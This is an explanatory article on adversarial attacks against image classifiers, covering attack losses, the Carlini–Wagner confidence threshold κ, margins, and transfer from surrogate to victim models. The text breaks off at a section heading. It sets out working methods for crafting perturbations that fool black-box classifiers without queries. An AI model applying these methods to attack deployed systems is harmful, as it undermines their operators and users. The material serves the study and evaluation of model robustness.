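# Confidence Thresholds in Adversarial Attack Losses and Their Effect on Transfer Between Models

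## Adversarial examples, transfer and attack losses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. The altered photograph looks like the original to a person, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now outputs a wrong class, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also reported that a perturbation (the change added to the input) computed on one network often fooled another network that had a different number of layers or was trained on different data, an effect researchers call transfer.

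Most attacks are optimisation procedures. The attacker picks a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the wrong output they want, and changes the pixels to lower it. Some losses stop decreasing once the wrong class leads by a set amount, called the confidence threshold. Researchers disagree about whether raising this threshold makes the resulting examples transfer better.

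An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs one particular wrong class, the target class. The difference matters most when there are many classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, whereas a targeted attack can change it from a dog to an airplane. Experiments in this field also use two easier datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes).

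### Surrogate and victim models

An attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to know which pixels to change and in which direction. Computing that gradient requires the model's weights, and an attack made with access to them is called a white-box attack. Companies that sell access to an image classifier usually keep the weights private, which leaves attackers with black-box attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred attacks, sorts black-box attacks by what the attacker can get from the model: a score for every class, only the final label, or nothing.

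An attacker who receives no output from the model they want to fool, the victim model, has to rely on transfer. They compute the adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose weights they have, and submit it to the victim. (Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class.) The method needs no trial queries, so the victim's operator has no series of strange requests to notice. In a small demonstration, Kurakin and colleagues printed photographs of a washing machine that had been altered without using the model in a phone app for image recognition. The app still misclassified the prints when it viewed them through the camera.

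Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute transfer between models to similar decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible images where a model's output switches from one class to another. Models trained for the same task tend to have boundaries in similar positions around a given image. Because these positions are not identical, an example that lies just past the surrogate's boundary may still fall short of the victim's.

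The transfer rate is the share of examples made on the surrogate that also fool the victim. It depends on what counts as fooling. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 examples with chosen target classes, and the victim misclassifies 400 of them but outputs the chosen class for only 50. The transfer rate is 40% if any wrong label counts and 5% if the label has to be the target class. Images that the victim misclassifies even before the attack also inflate the rate. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore kept only images that every network in their test classified correctly.

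### Logits, probabilities and the margin

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit, and the model outputs the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

For example, a model with three classes might assign the original picture a logit of 5 for the true class, 2 for the target class and 1 for the remaining class. A targeted attack changes the picture until the logits are 3, 6 and 1.

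| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | 0.936 | 3 | 0.047 |
| Target | 2 | 0.047 | 6 | 0.946 |
| Other | 1 | 0.017 | 1 | 0.006 |

The margin is the target class's logit minus the highest other logit. Here it rises from 2 − 5 = −3 to 6 − 3 = 3. A positive margin means the targeted attack has succeeded on that model. A victim model has its own logits for the same altered picture. If these were 4, 3 and 1, its margin would be 3 − 4 = −1, and the example would not have transferred.

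The same margin can correspond to very different target probabilities. With three classes, a margin of 3 can correspond to a probability of about 0.95. With 1,000 classes, it would correspond to about 0.02 if all 999 others were exactly 3 below the target, though the model would still output the target class.

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, and many attacks still use it. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a class. In the example, the attack lowers the target class's cross-entropy from 3.07 to 0.055. The derivative of this loss with respect to the target's logit is the target probability minus 1, so its size drops from 0.95 before the attack to 0.05 after it, and would be around 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Cross-entropy has no threshold, but in a targeted attack it behaves a little as if it had one, because its gradient shrinks toward zero as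 the target probability nears 1.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead raises the cross-entropy of the true class. The gradient is small at the start, while the model is confident and right, and large once the model is wrong. A gradient that shrinks as the attack nears success is a problem of targeted attacks.

### Measuring the change

Distortion is the size of the perturbation. Papers report it in several units, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that none of the usual distances is a perfect measure of what people notice. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

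- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation: square the change in every pixel value, add the squares up and take the root. Many tiny changes and a few larger ones can have the same L2 norm.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An L∞ limit of 16/255 lets an attacker alter every pixel in the picture, each by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps.
- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is a logarithmic measure in decibels. It starts from the root-mean-square change, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, and equals −20 · log₁₀ of that change. A higher PSNR means a smaller perturbation, and halving the change adds about 6 decibels.

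An L∞ limit sets a maximum for the L2 norm of a perturbation but doesn't determine its actual value. Wang and colleagues run their benchmark on three-channel images of 224 × 224 pixels, with the L∞ limit at 16/255. If an attack uses the whole limit on every pixel value, the L2 norm is about 24.3 and the PSNR about 24 decibels. An attack within the same limit that barely changes most pixels can have a far smaller L2 norm, so two attacks with the same L∞ budget may differ considerably in distortion. Szegedy and colleagues reported an average root-mean-square change of 0.0065 for their ImageNet examples, which corresponds to a PSNR of nearly 44 decibels.

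### Fixed-budget attacks

In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker first limits the size of the perturbation, usually to an L∞ norm of at most ε, and then optimizes the loss as far as possible within that limit.

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

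where x is the picture, y its true class and J the cross-entropy. Every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why so crude a step can work with a linear model. If the model has n inputs with weights of average size m, then shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight moves the score by εmn. With many thousands of pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large one. They argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to succeed. In their often-reprinted illustration, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, show as well, an ε of 0.007 turns a panda into a gibbon as far as the network GoogLeNet is concerned.

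Kurakin and colleagues made the method iterative. Their version, called I-FGSM or the basic iterative method, repeats the sign step with a small step size α and clips every pixel value to within ε of the original after each step. They set α to one brightness level and took 20 steps for ε = 16. A targeted attack reverses the sign of the step to decrease the cross-entropy for the target class instead of increasing it for the true class. Because each step uses only the sign of the gradient, a small gradient moves a pixel as far as a large one, unless it is exactly zero.

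Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same loop. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start it from a random point inside the allowed region, project the result back into the region after every step, and rerun it from other starting points to check that the outcome does not depend on where it starts.

Dong and colleagues suspected that I-FGSM overfits because it greedily follows the surrogate's gradient to a local maximum specific to that network, producing examples that fail on other models. Their method, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. At each step, the attacker multiplies a running total of earlier gradients by μ, adds the new gradient divided by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), and moves the example by the sign of the total. Setting μ = 0 gives I-FGSM.

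Xie and colleagues make the same diagnosis and address it with data augmentation. At each step of DI²-FGSM, with probability p, the attacker randomly resizes the image and randomly pads it with zeros before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation cannot depend on exact pixel positions. They used p = 0.5 and also combined the method with momentum. However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that the resizing harms transfer when the surrogate has been hardened against attacks.

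### Minimum-distance attacks

In a minimum-distance attack, the attacker fixes a success condition, normally a wrong label, and searches for the smallest perturbation that meets it. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way from the start, minimising the L2 norm of the perturbation on condition that the model outputs the target class and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

DeepFool is an untargeted attack of this kind. *DeepFool* (2015) defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest one that changes the label. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the attack treats the network as linear, with a flat boundary between each pair of classes, and takes the best step for that simplified network. Because the real boundaries are curved, it then repeats the process from the new position, stopping as soon as the label changes.

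The Carlini–Wagner attack, in its usual L2 form, minimises a sum of two terms:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where δ is the perturbation and f a loss that Carlini and Wagner build from the margin, with a confidence threshold κ that they set to 0 by default. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the terms. If c is too small, the picture hardly moves and the attack fails; if it is too large, the search races toward the target class and neglects the distance. Carlini and Wagner run a binary search for the smallest c that still succeeds. To keep pixel values legal they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise over w.

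Dong and colleagues object that a method of this kind does not guarantee a perturbation below any given limit. That is true, and it makes a fair comparison with the FGSM family difficult, because those attacks control the distortion and let the margin vary, while this method does the reverse. However, the loss can be chosen separately from the search, so an attacker can run PGD with a margin-based loss.

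### Where to stop

In the three-class example, a minimum-distance attack that requires only the target label would stop at logits of around 3.9, 4 and 1, just past the surrogate's boundary and well before 3, 6 and 1. A fixed-budget attack would have steps left at that point and could continue. Once the example fools the surrogate, should the attack stop, continue to a set margin, or never stop?

Researchers have defended four positions on the confidence threshold. Some would raise it, so that the example lies deep inside the target class on the surrogate and keeps some margin on a victim whose boundary lies elsewhere. Others distrust it because they think the margin in the surrogate's logits poorly predicts whether an example will transfer. A third group would replace it with a loss that never goes flat, such as the negative of the target class's logit, so that every step strengthens the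 target class. Researchers who build universal perturbations, each of which must fool a model on many inputs, keep the threshold as a cap, so that the optimization stops pushing inputs that are already well past the boundary and concentrates on the rest.

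## How a loss with a confidence threshold is built

Gradient descent cannot directly optimize the condition "the model outputs the target class". The predicted label stays constant over large regions of image space and jumps at the decision boundary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a loss f that changes gradually with the image and is at most zero exactly when the model outputs the target class. An attacker can then lower f step by step until it reaches zero or below, which means the attack has succeeded.

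Many functions meet this requirement or come close to it, and Carlini and Wagner compared seven of them. These functions differ in where they reach zero, how steep they are at the original image, and whether they keep falling after the attack has succeeded.

### The seven candidates

In the table, pₜ and zₜ are the target class's probability and logit, and p* and z* are the highest probability and logit among the other classes. The notation (e)⁺ means e if e is positive and 0 otherwise. The softplus function, log(1 + exp(e)), is a smooth version of (e)⁺ that equals log 2 at e = 0. All logarithms are natural.

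| Loss | Working form | Reaches zero when | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −log pₜ − log 2 | pₜ = 0.5 | keeps falling |
| f2 | (p* − pₜ)⁺ | pₜ = p* | flat |
| f3 | softplus(p* − pₜ) − log 2 | pₜ = p* | keeps falling |
| f4 | (0.5 − pₜ)⁺ | pₜ = 0.5 | flat |
| f5 | −log(2pₜ) | pₜ = 0.5 | keeps falling |
| f6 | (z* − zₜ)⁺ | zₜ = z* | flat |
| f7 | softplus(z* − zₜ) − log 2 | zₜ = z* | keeps falling, ever more slowly |

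The rows for f1 and f5 differ from the paper, where both have sign errors. The printed f1 is 1 minus the target class's cross-entropy. In the three-class example, the cross-entropy is 3.07 on the original picture and 0.055 on the altered one, so the printed f1 is −2.07 before the attack and 0.945 after it. By the paper's requirement, the original picture would count as a success and the adversarial example as a failure. The printed f5 is −log(2pₜ − 2), which has no real value because pₜ is never above 1 and 2pₜ − 2 is therefore never positive.

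The errors probably date from a revision. An earlier version of the paper lists the losses for untargeted attacks, in terms of the true class's probability pₛ. There f1 is 1 minus the true class's cross-entropy and f5 is −log(2 − 2pₛ), and both correctly fall as pₛ falls. A targeted attack has to raise the target class's probability instead, and the targeted versions of f1 and f5 have sign errors. Carlini has since used the list as a proofreading exercise for language models. In *Initial Query* (2024), a transcript on his website, a model is given the requirement and the seven formulas and has to identify the wrong ones. The grading program rejects the answers "5" and "4 and 5", both of which miss f1.

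Repairing f1 requires changing its constant as well as its sign. Reversing the sign alone gives cross-entropy minus 1, which reaches zero at a target probability of about 0.37, when another class could still have a probability of 0.63. Subtracting log 2 instead of 1 moves the zero to 0.5 and makes f1 the same function as the repaired f5.

Of the seven losses, f4 is the simplest with a threshold on probability. It falls linearly as the target class's probability rises to 0.5, and is flat above that. A class with more than half the probability must be the model's output, so f4 never flattens before the attack succeeds, but it can keep falling afterward. For example, if a model gives the target class 0.4 and two other classes 0.3 each, it outputs the target class, but f4 is still 0.1. Strictly speaking, f4 therefore meets only half of the requirement, as do the repaired f1 and f5.

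The hinge loss on the logits, f6, reaches zero exactly when the target class's logit equals the largest logit among the other classes. The loss f2, which uses the softmax outputs, reaches zero at the same point because softmax preserves the order of the classes. The same images are therefore adversarial under both losses, but the gradients differ, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### The test on MNIST

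Carlini and Wagner tested the seven losses on 1,000 MNIST digits. In what they call the average case, they chose the target class at random from the incorrect classes. For each digit, they tried 20 values of the weight c in a binary search and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent at each value. They used the tanh change of variables to keep pixel values in the valid range. The attack found an adversarial example for 55% of the digits with f4 and for all of them with f6.

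The later stopping point of f4 is too small a difference to explain this gap. The main cause is the softmax function. The derivative of the target probability with respect to the target's logit is

∂pₜ/∂zₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ),

which is tiny when pₜ is tiny. Suppose the network gives the target class a probability of 0.000001 on the original digit, which is quite possible for a network that is 99.5% accurate on MNIST. Raising the target's logit by a small amount then lowers f4 by only a millionth of that amount. The same increase lowers f6 by its full size, because f6 never passes through the softmax function.

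The weight c has to make up for the small gradient, since a step away from the original picture lowers the total loss only if c · f falls by more than the squared distance grows. With a gradient around a millionth of the usual size, c has to be around a million, and Carlini and Wagner report that the average weight for f4 was about 10⁶. But the gradient grows during the search, and by the time the target probability reaches 0.5, the derivative is 0.25, about 250,000 times its starting value. A weight just large enough to start the search is then far too large near the boundary, so no single c works for the whole path. The logit hinge has a constant slope with respect to the logits, so one moderate c works throughout.

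A second set of results, in the earlier version of the paper, supports this explanation. These results are for the untargeted forms of the same losses, again with 1,000 instances and the change of variables.

| Loss, untargeted form | Success | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| f1, log of the true class's probability | 100% | 2.03 |
| f2, hinge on probabilities | 78% | 1.34 |
| f3, softplus on probabilities | 53% | 1.33 |
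| f4, probability above 0.5 | 73% | 1.58 |
| f5, log of the remaining probability | 100% | 1.11 |
| f6, hinge on logits | 100% | 1.11 |
| f7, softplus on logits | 100% | 1.13 |

The three losses that sometimes failed, f2, f3 and f4, use probabilities without a logarithm. The logarithm in f5 cancels the effect of the softmax function, so the derivative of f5 with respect to the true class's logit is pₛ, which is close to 1 when the model classifies the image confidently.

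The loss f1 succeeded every time but needed almost twice the perturbation of f5, f6 and f7. In its untargeted form, f1 has no lower limit. It keeps falling as the true class's probability approaches zero, so gradient descent can always lower the sum by moving the picture further from the original. Carlini and Wagner call the results "very strong, but very distant" adversarial examples, and say they put the (e)⁺ into most of the candidates to prevent this. The losses f6 and f7 performed almost equally well, although f7 has no sharp corner and its gradient only fades after success. This suggests that the corner matters little when the only aim is to change the label. It becomes useful when an attacker wants to choose exactly where the loss stops falling.

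Logits have another advantage on networks with very confident outputs. Training a network with defensive distillation makes its logits far larger than usual. The softmax gradient then becomes so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and Szegedy and colleagues' search, which used cross-entropy as its loss, found no adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner report that the same search no longer fails when their logit loss replaces cross-entropy.

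### From the hinge to κ

With m = zₜ − z* for the margin, f6 is max(−m, 0). It falls as the margin rises and becomes flat once the margin reaches zero. To make it fall until the target class leads by κ, replace the zero point:

(κ − m)⁺ = max(κ − m, 0).

Subtracting the constant κ changes no gradient and gives the formula that Carlini and Wagner use in their final attack:

f(x′) = max(z* − zₜ, −κ) = max(−m, −κ).

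Some software uses the first form and some the second. The only practical difference is how to read the loss value. In the first form, a loss of zero means that the margin has reached κ. In the second, it means only that the target class is tied with the highest-scoring other class, and the margin reaches κ when the loss falls to −κ.

For an untargeted attack, the true class's logit zₛ takes the place of the best rival's, and the best wrong class takes the place of the target:

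f(x′) = max(zₛ − highest wrong logit, −κ).

This loss becomes flat when any wrong class leads the true class by κ. Which wrong class that is may change during the attack.

In the earlier version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner describe control over confidence as a "side benefit" of the formula. They raised κ above its default of 0 only to test whether higher-confidence examples transfer.

The three-class example shows how κ affects the gradient. The logits are in the order true class, target class, other class, and the gradient is with respect to them. The last row adds a picture that the attack has pushed somewhat further.

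| Logits | Margin | Loss, κ = 0 | Gradient, κ = 0 | Loss, κ = 5 | Gradient, κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | −3 | 3 | (1, −1, 0) | 3 | (1, −1, 0) |
| 3, 6, 1 | 3 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −3 | (1, −1, 0) |
| 2, 7.5, 1 | 5.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −5 | (0, 0, 0) |

On the original image, the gradients for κ = 0 and κ = 5 are identical. A higher threshold only delays the point at which the gradient becomes zero. Until then, gradient descent lowers the true class's logit and raises the target's with equal weight. The third class doesn't affect the gradient unless its logit becomes the largest apart from the target's. At the threshold, the gradient drops abruptly to zero.

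On the original picture, the cross-entropy gradient is about (0.94, −0.95, 0.02), nearly the same as the hinge's. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that when a model is confident in a wrong class (for the attacker, any class other than the target), the cross-entropy gradient is approximately the gradient of that class's logit minus the gradient of the target's. The two losses differ later, when the cross-entropy gradient fades gradually while the hinge keeps its full slope up to κ.

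Ozbulak and colleagues also compared the speed of the losses on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using the same total size for every step with every loss. Cross-entropy took 55 steps on average to reach the target label, and their version of the Carlini–Wagner loss, with κ = 20, took 95. This comparison isn't a clean test of the hinge, because they weighted the two logits' gradients separately to bring the margin to 20, while the hinge weights them equally. Their timings are easier to interpret. Computing the perturbation took only about 3% longer with the Carlini–Wagner loss than with the fastest alternative, so the attack's reputation for slowness comes from its long search over c.

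### Past the threshold in a minimum-distance attack

Once the margin exceeds κ, c · f is constant and only the distance term can still decrease. Gradient descent therefore moves the picture back toward the original, which lowers the margin. When the margin drops below κ, the hinge has a nonzero gradient again and pushes the margin back up. The search ends up at a margin of about κ.

In a simplified model, the margin starts at −3 and rises by 10 for every unit of L2 norm in the best direction, so a perturbation of norm r gives a margin of 10r − 3. The attack needs r = 0.3 when κ = 0 and r = 0.8 when κ = 5. The higher threshold therefore makes the perturbation 2.7 times as large, which lowers the PSNR by 8.5 decibels.

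Below the threshold, the attacker minimises r² − c(10r − 3), which has its minimum at r = 5c. So c must be at least 0.06 to reach a margin of 0 and at least 0.16 to reach a margin of 5. Once c is large enough to reach the threshold, raising it further leaves the minimum there, because increasing r would add distance without lowering the other term. With κ = 5 and c = 0.1, the minimum is at r = 0.5, where the margin is 2. The model outputs the target class, but with less than half the margin that κ specifies.

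The binary search for c also has to check that the margin has reached κ before it accepts an example and tries a smaller c. If it accepts any example with the target label, it will keep lowering c until it reaches 0.06, where the margin is 0, and setting κ = 5 will have had no effect.

In the straight-line model, any large c gives the right answer. Carlini and Wagner say the same holds in theory for f2, f4 and f6: as c grows without limit, the best solution of the weighted sum becomes the smallest perturbation that meets the condition. It does not hold for the losses that keep falling, because a huge weight on them would reward moving ever further away. In practice, gradient descent is sensitive to c. The earlier version of the paper reports a sweep of c from 0.01 to 1,000,000 with f2. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 1, gave stable results from 1 to 100 and got worse above 100.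 Taking the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best one they found in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

The hinge also works with other measures of distance. For their L∞ attack, Carlini and Wagner found that adding the L∞ norm to c · f failed. The norm depends only on the pixel value that changes most, so gradient descent alternated between pixels, reducing one's change while another's grew. They kept the classification loss f but replaced the norm with a penalty on every pixel change above a limit τ, and lowered τ by 10% each time the search kept all changes below it.

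### Past the threshold in a fixed-budget attack

A fixed-budget attack has no distance term to pull the image back toward the original. Once the margin passes κ, the gradient is exactly zero, and the next update depends on how the attack turns gradients into steps.

With plain sign steps, as in I-FGSM and PGD, the image stops changing once the margin reaches κ, because the gradient is then zero and so is its sign. Take an attack of 20 steps in which each step changes every pixel value by one brightness level and raises the margin by 0.7, starting from −3. With κ = 0, the margin is 0.5 after 5 steps, and the remaining 15 steps change nothing. With κ = 5, the image changes for 12 steps and ends at a margin of 5.4. If the perturbation limit is 16 levels, neither attack reaches it. The threshold therefore restricts distortion even though the formula for f contains no distance, and two attacks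 with the same nominal budget can differ in distortion because their values of κ differ. The final margin exceeds κ by at most the gain of one step.

Random transformations complicate this a little. The attack by Xie and colleagues computes the gradient from a resized and padded copy of the picture. The margin on that copy may be below κ when the margin on the picture itself is above it, or the reverse. The attack can therefore resume after a pause, depending on which copy is drawn.

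With momentum, the threshold κ only weakly restricts the perturbation. When the new gradient is zero, MI-FGSM just multiplies its running total of gradients by μ, which shrinks the total (or leaves it unchanged if μ = 1) but doesn't change any signs. Every pixel value therefore keeps moving in its last direction by the full step size until it reaches the limit ε. In the example above, the attack would pass κ = 5 after 12 steps and then use up the rest of the budget. The later steps follow old gradients and may or may not raise the margin further.

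A hinge loss can also cause a programming error. Past the threshold its gradient is exactly zero, so when MI-FGSM divides the new gradient by its L1 norm, it divides zero by zero, which a computer records as "not a number". That value enters the running total and spreads from there to every pixel of the picture. The problem is rare with cross-entropy, because its gradient becomes small long before rounding turns it into an exact zero. The usual fix is to add a tiny constant to the divisor or to skip the division when the gradient is zero. The equal-sized steps of Ozbulak and colleagues contain the same division and need the same protection when used with a hinge.

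### Converting a margin into a probability

Papers often describe adversarial examples by the probability the model assigns, "99% confident", while κ is a difference between logits. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(zₜ) gives

pₜ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − zₜ)),

where the sum runs over the K − 1 other classes. The strongest rival contributes exactly e^(−m). Each of the others contributes something between 0 and e^(−m), as none of them has a higher logit than the strongest rival. The sum therefore lies between e^(−m) and (K − 1)e^(−m), and the probability lies between

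1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) and 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The probability is at its lower limit when all the other classes are tied, and it approaches its upper limit when one of them scores far higher than the rest.

| Margin | Lower limit, K = 10 | Lower limit, K = 1,000 | Upper limit, any K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.020 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.129 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.957 | 0.99995 |
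| 20 | 0.99999998 | 0.999998 | 0.999999998 |

On MNIST or CIFAR-10, κ = 5 guarantees a target probability of at least 0.94. On ImageNet, the same κ guarantees only 0.13, although the actual value can be anything up to 0.99. An attacker who wants a guaranteed probability p can turn the lower limit around:

m = log((K − 1) · p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.9, this gives a margin of 4.4 with ten classes and 9.1 with 1,000. The same formula converts f4's threshold, a target probability of 0.5, to a margin between 0 and 2.2 with ten classes and between 0 and 6.9 with 1,000. Because f4 stops at a fixed probability, its final margin can vary within these ranges. The reverse holds for f6, which stops at a fixed margin.

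Probabilities are useless for setting a threshold at high margins. With two classes, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the target probability to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. Margins of 20 and 40 therefore give the same softmax output, though they are easy to tell apart in the logits. A margin of 20 may not mean the same thing on two different networks, since networks differ in the scale of their logits.

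### A threshold in the loss or in the stop condition

An attacker can also leave the loss unchanged and put the threshold in the attack's stopping rule. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, attacking networks that classify a photograph as "original" or "manipulated" (for example, resized). Attacks in popular software packages usually stop at the first image that gets the wrong label, which leaves it just across the decision boundary. Li and colleagues continued the attack until the margin exceeded κ, and recorded a failure if it never did.

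They had first tried to control attack strength through distortion, running the attack until the PSNR fell to a set value. This worked badly in their preliminary experiments because a more distorted image was not always further inside the wrong class. They blame the complicated shape of the decision boundary and the vanishing gradients of losses computed from the softmax output.

The stop condition works with any iterative attack, and Li and colleagues applied it to I-FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack. It does not change the direction of any step, so I-FGSM with cross-entropy follows the same path whether κ is 0 or 5, but stops later when κ is 5. A threshold inside the loss instead removes the gradient once κ is reached, even though the attack may still be running. A minimum-distance attack then moves the image back toward the original, while an attack with momentum keeps moving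 it onward. A stop condition ends the run before either can happen, and so also avoids the division by zero.

Unlike the threshold in the loss, the stop condition guarantees the margin of every example the attack returns. Li and colleagues observed that a standard implementation of the Carlini–Wagner attack did not always reach a margin of κ, depending on the number of iterations and other settings, so they added their stop condition to it with the same κ.

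The margin can fall short for several reasons. The weight c may be too small, as in the straight-line example, or the search may run out of steps. Software often allows far fewer than the 20 values of c and 10,000 iterations in the original paper. The version in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, a software library for testing classifiers, tries 5 values with at most 1,000 iterations each by default, and it can stop a run early. Trying fewer values of c also makes the search coarser, so an example that reaches κ may be further from the original than necessary. The search can also settle in a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner restart theirs from random points close to the original picture, which reduced the distortion by 12% on average in the earlier version of the paper. In a fixed-budget attack, the limit ε may be too tight for the chosen margin.

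Rounding the finished image can reduce the margin. The optimisation treats brightness as continuous, but an image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels. Rounding a digit of 28 × 28 pixels can shift it by an L2 norm of up to 0.055, almost a fifth of the 0.3 in the straight-line example. With κ = 0 the example lies right at the boundary, so a slight shift may make the attack fail. Carlini and Wagner report success rates after rounding and, when rounding breaks an attack, repair the image by changing one pixel value at a time.

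A stop condition discards the pictures that never reach the margin. If many fail, the average distortion covers only the pictures that were easy to attack, and it will look too low. This hardly affects Li and colleagues, whose attacks reached the required margin on the surrogate for all or nearly all of the pictures. In other experiments, a reader needs the failure rate on the surrogate to judge the distortion figures. When the threshold is in the loss, the reader needs the margin the examples actually reached, because κ is only the margin at which the loss would have become flat.

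## The case for a high threshold

An example that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the victim's, so one remedy is to push it deeper into the target class. Carlini and Wagner hypothesized that examples transfer more often when the surrogate misclassifies them more strongly.

### A guarantee from the difference in margins

Write m_S for the target class's margin on the surrogate and m_V for its margin on the victim, both measured on the finished adversarial picture. Let D = m_S − m_V be the difference. If the attack has reached its threshold, m_S is at least κ, so

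m_V = m_S − D ≥ κ − D.

If D is smaller than κ, the victim's margin is positive and the victim outputs the target class. An attacker who knew that the two margins never differed by more than 5 could guarantee transfer by setting κ just above 5.

In practice the difference varies from picture to picture, and a few differences may be very large. An example can fail only if its D is κ or more, so the failure rate is at most the share of examples with a difference that large. Markov's inequality limits this share. For any quantity that is never negative, the share of cases at or above κ is at most the mean divided by κ. Applied to the absolute difference, it gives

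failure rate ≤ (mean of |D|) / κ.

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 examples with κ = 20, and the mean absolute difference is 4. The absolute differences then add up to 4,000, so at most 200 of them can be 20 or larger. Only those examples can fail, so at least 80% transfer with the target class intact.

The inequality holds for every distribution of differences, even one in which 800 examples have no difference and 200 have a difference of exactly 20. Ordinary distributions fall well within the bound. The last column below assumes that D follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, which also gives a mean absolute difference of about 4.

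| κ | Failure rate, Markov limit | Failure rate, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.003% |

On these assumptions, the case for a high threshold is very strong, because raising κ from 0 to 10 increases the attack's success rate from half to nearly 100%.

### When the difference grows with κ

The table keeps the mean difference at 4 in every row, but the difference may not stay constant in a real attack. Each step follows the surrogate's gradient to raise m_S, and it raises m_V only to the extent that the same pixel changes also affect the victim. As the attack continues, the surrogate's margin may therefore exceed the victim's by a growing amount.

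In the straight-line model from the previous section, the surrogate's margin starts at −3 and rises by 10 for every unit of L2 norm. Suppose three victim models also start at −3, but their margins rise by only 4, 1 and 0 per unit when the image moves along the surrogate's gradient.

| κ | L2 norm | Victim margin, slope 4 | Victim margin, slope 1 | Victim margin, slope 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −1.8 | −2.7 | −3 |
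| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −2.2 | −3 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 6.2 | −0.7 | −3 |
| 40 | 4.3 | 14.2 | 1.3 | −3 |

The example transfers to the victim with slope 4 once κ exceeds 4.5, and to the victim with slope 1 once κ exceeds 27. It never transfers to the victim with slope 0, whose margin does not change as the surrogate's margin rises.

For the victim with slope 4, the difference in margins grows from 1.8 at κ = 0 to 25.8 at κ = 40, but the example still transfers because κ grows faster. Markov's inequality doesn't capture this. The difference divided by κ never drops below 0.6, so the inequality would allow a failure rate of 60% where nothing fails. To support a high threshold, it is therefore enough that the victim's margin keeps rising along the surrogate's path, even if the difference grows too. However, a higher threshold also increases distortion, and the perturbation at κ = 40 is 14 times as large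 as at κ = 0.

Real networks are nonlinear, so the slope may change along the way. If the early steps alter features that both models use but the later ones depend on quirks of the surrogate, the victim's margin would level off or fall. How often this happens has to be measured, but an attack can succeed often on a surrogate and still almost never transfer. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. One of its baselines uses an image generator, guided by the gradient of the classifier ResNet-50, to redraw a picture until ResNet-50 outputs the target class. This worked for 93.33% of 600 combinations of picture and target class, but five other networks output the target class for an average of only 0.20%.

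*RaPA* (2025), which proposes an attack that randomly disables some of the surrogate's parameters, describes a milder case. A rival attack, CFM, had a higher success rate on the surrogate but transferred less well, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Neither comparison varies κ, and both measure success rates rather than margins, so they don't refute the case for a high threshold. But they make it hard to assume that the difference in margins stays small.

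### Two published bounds

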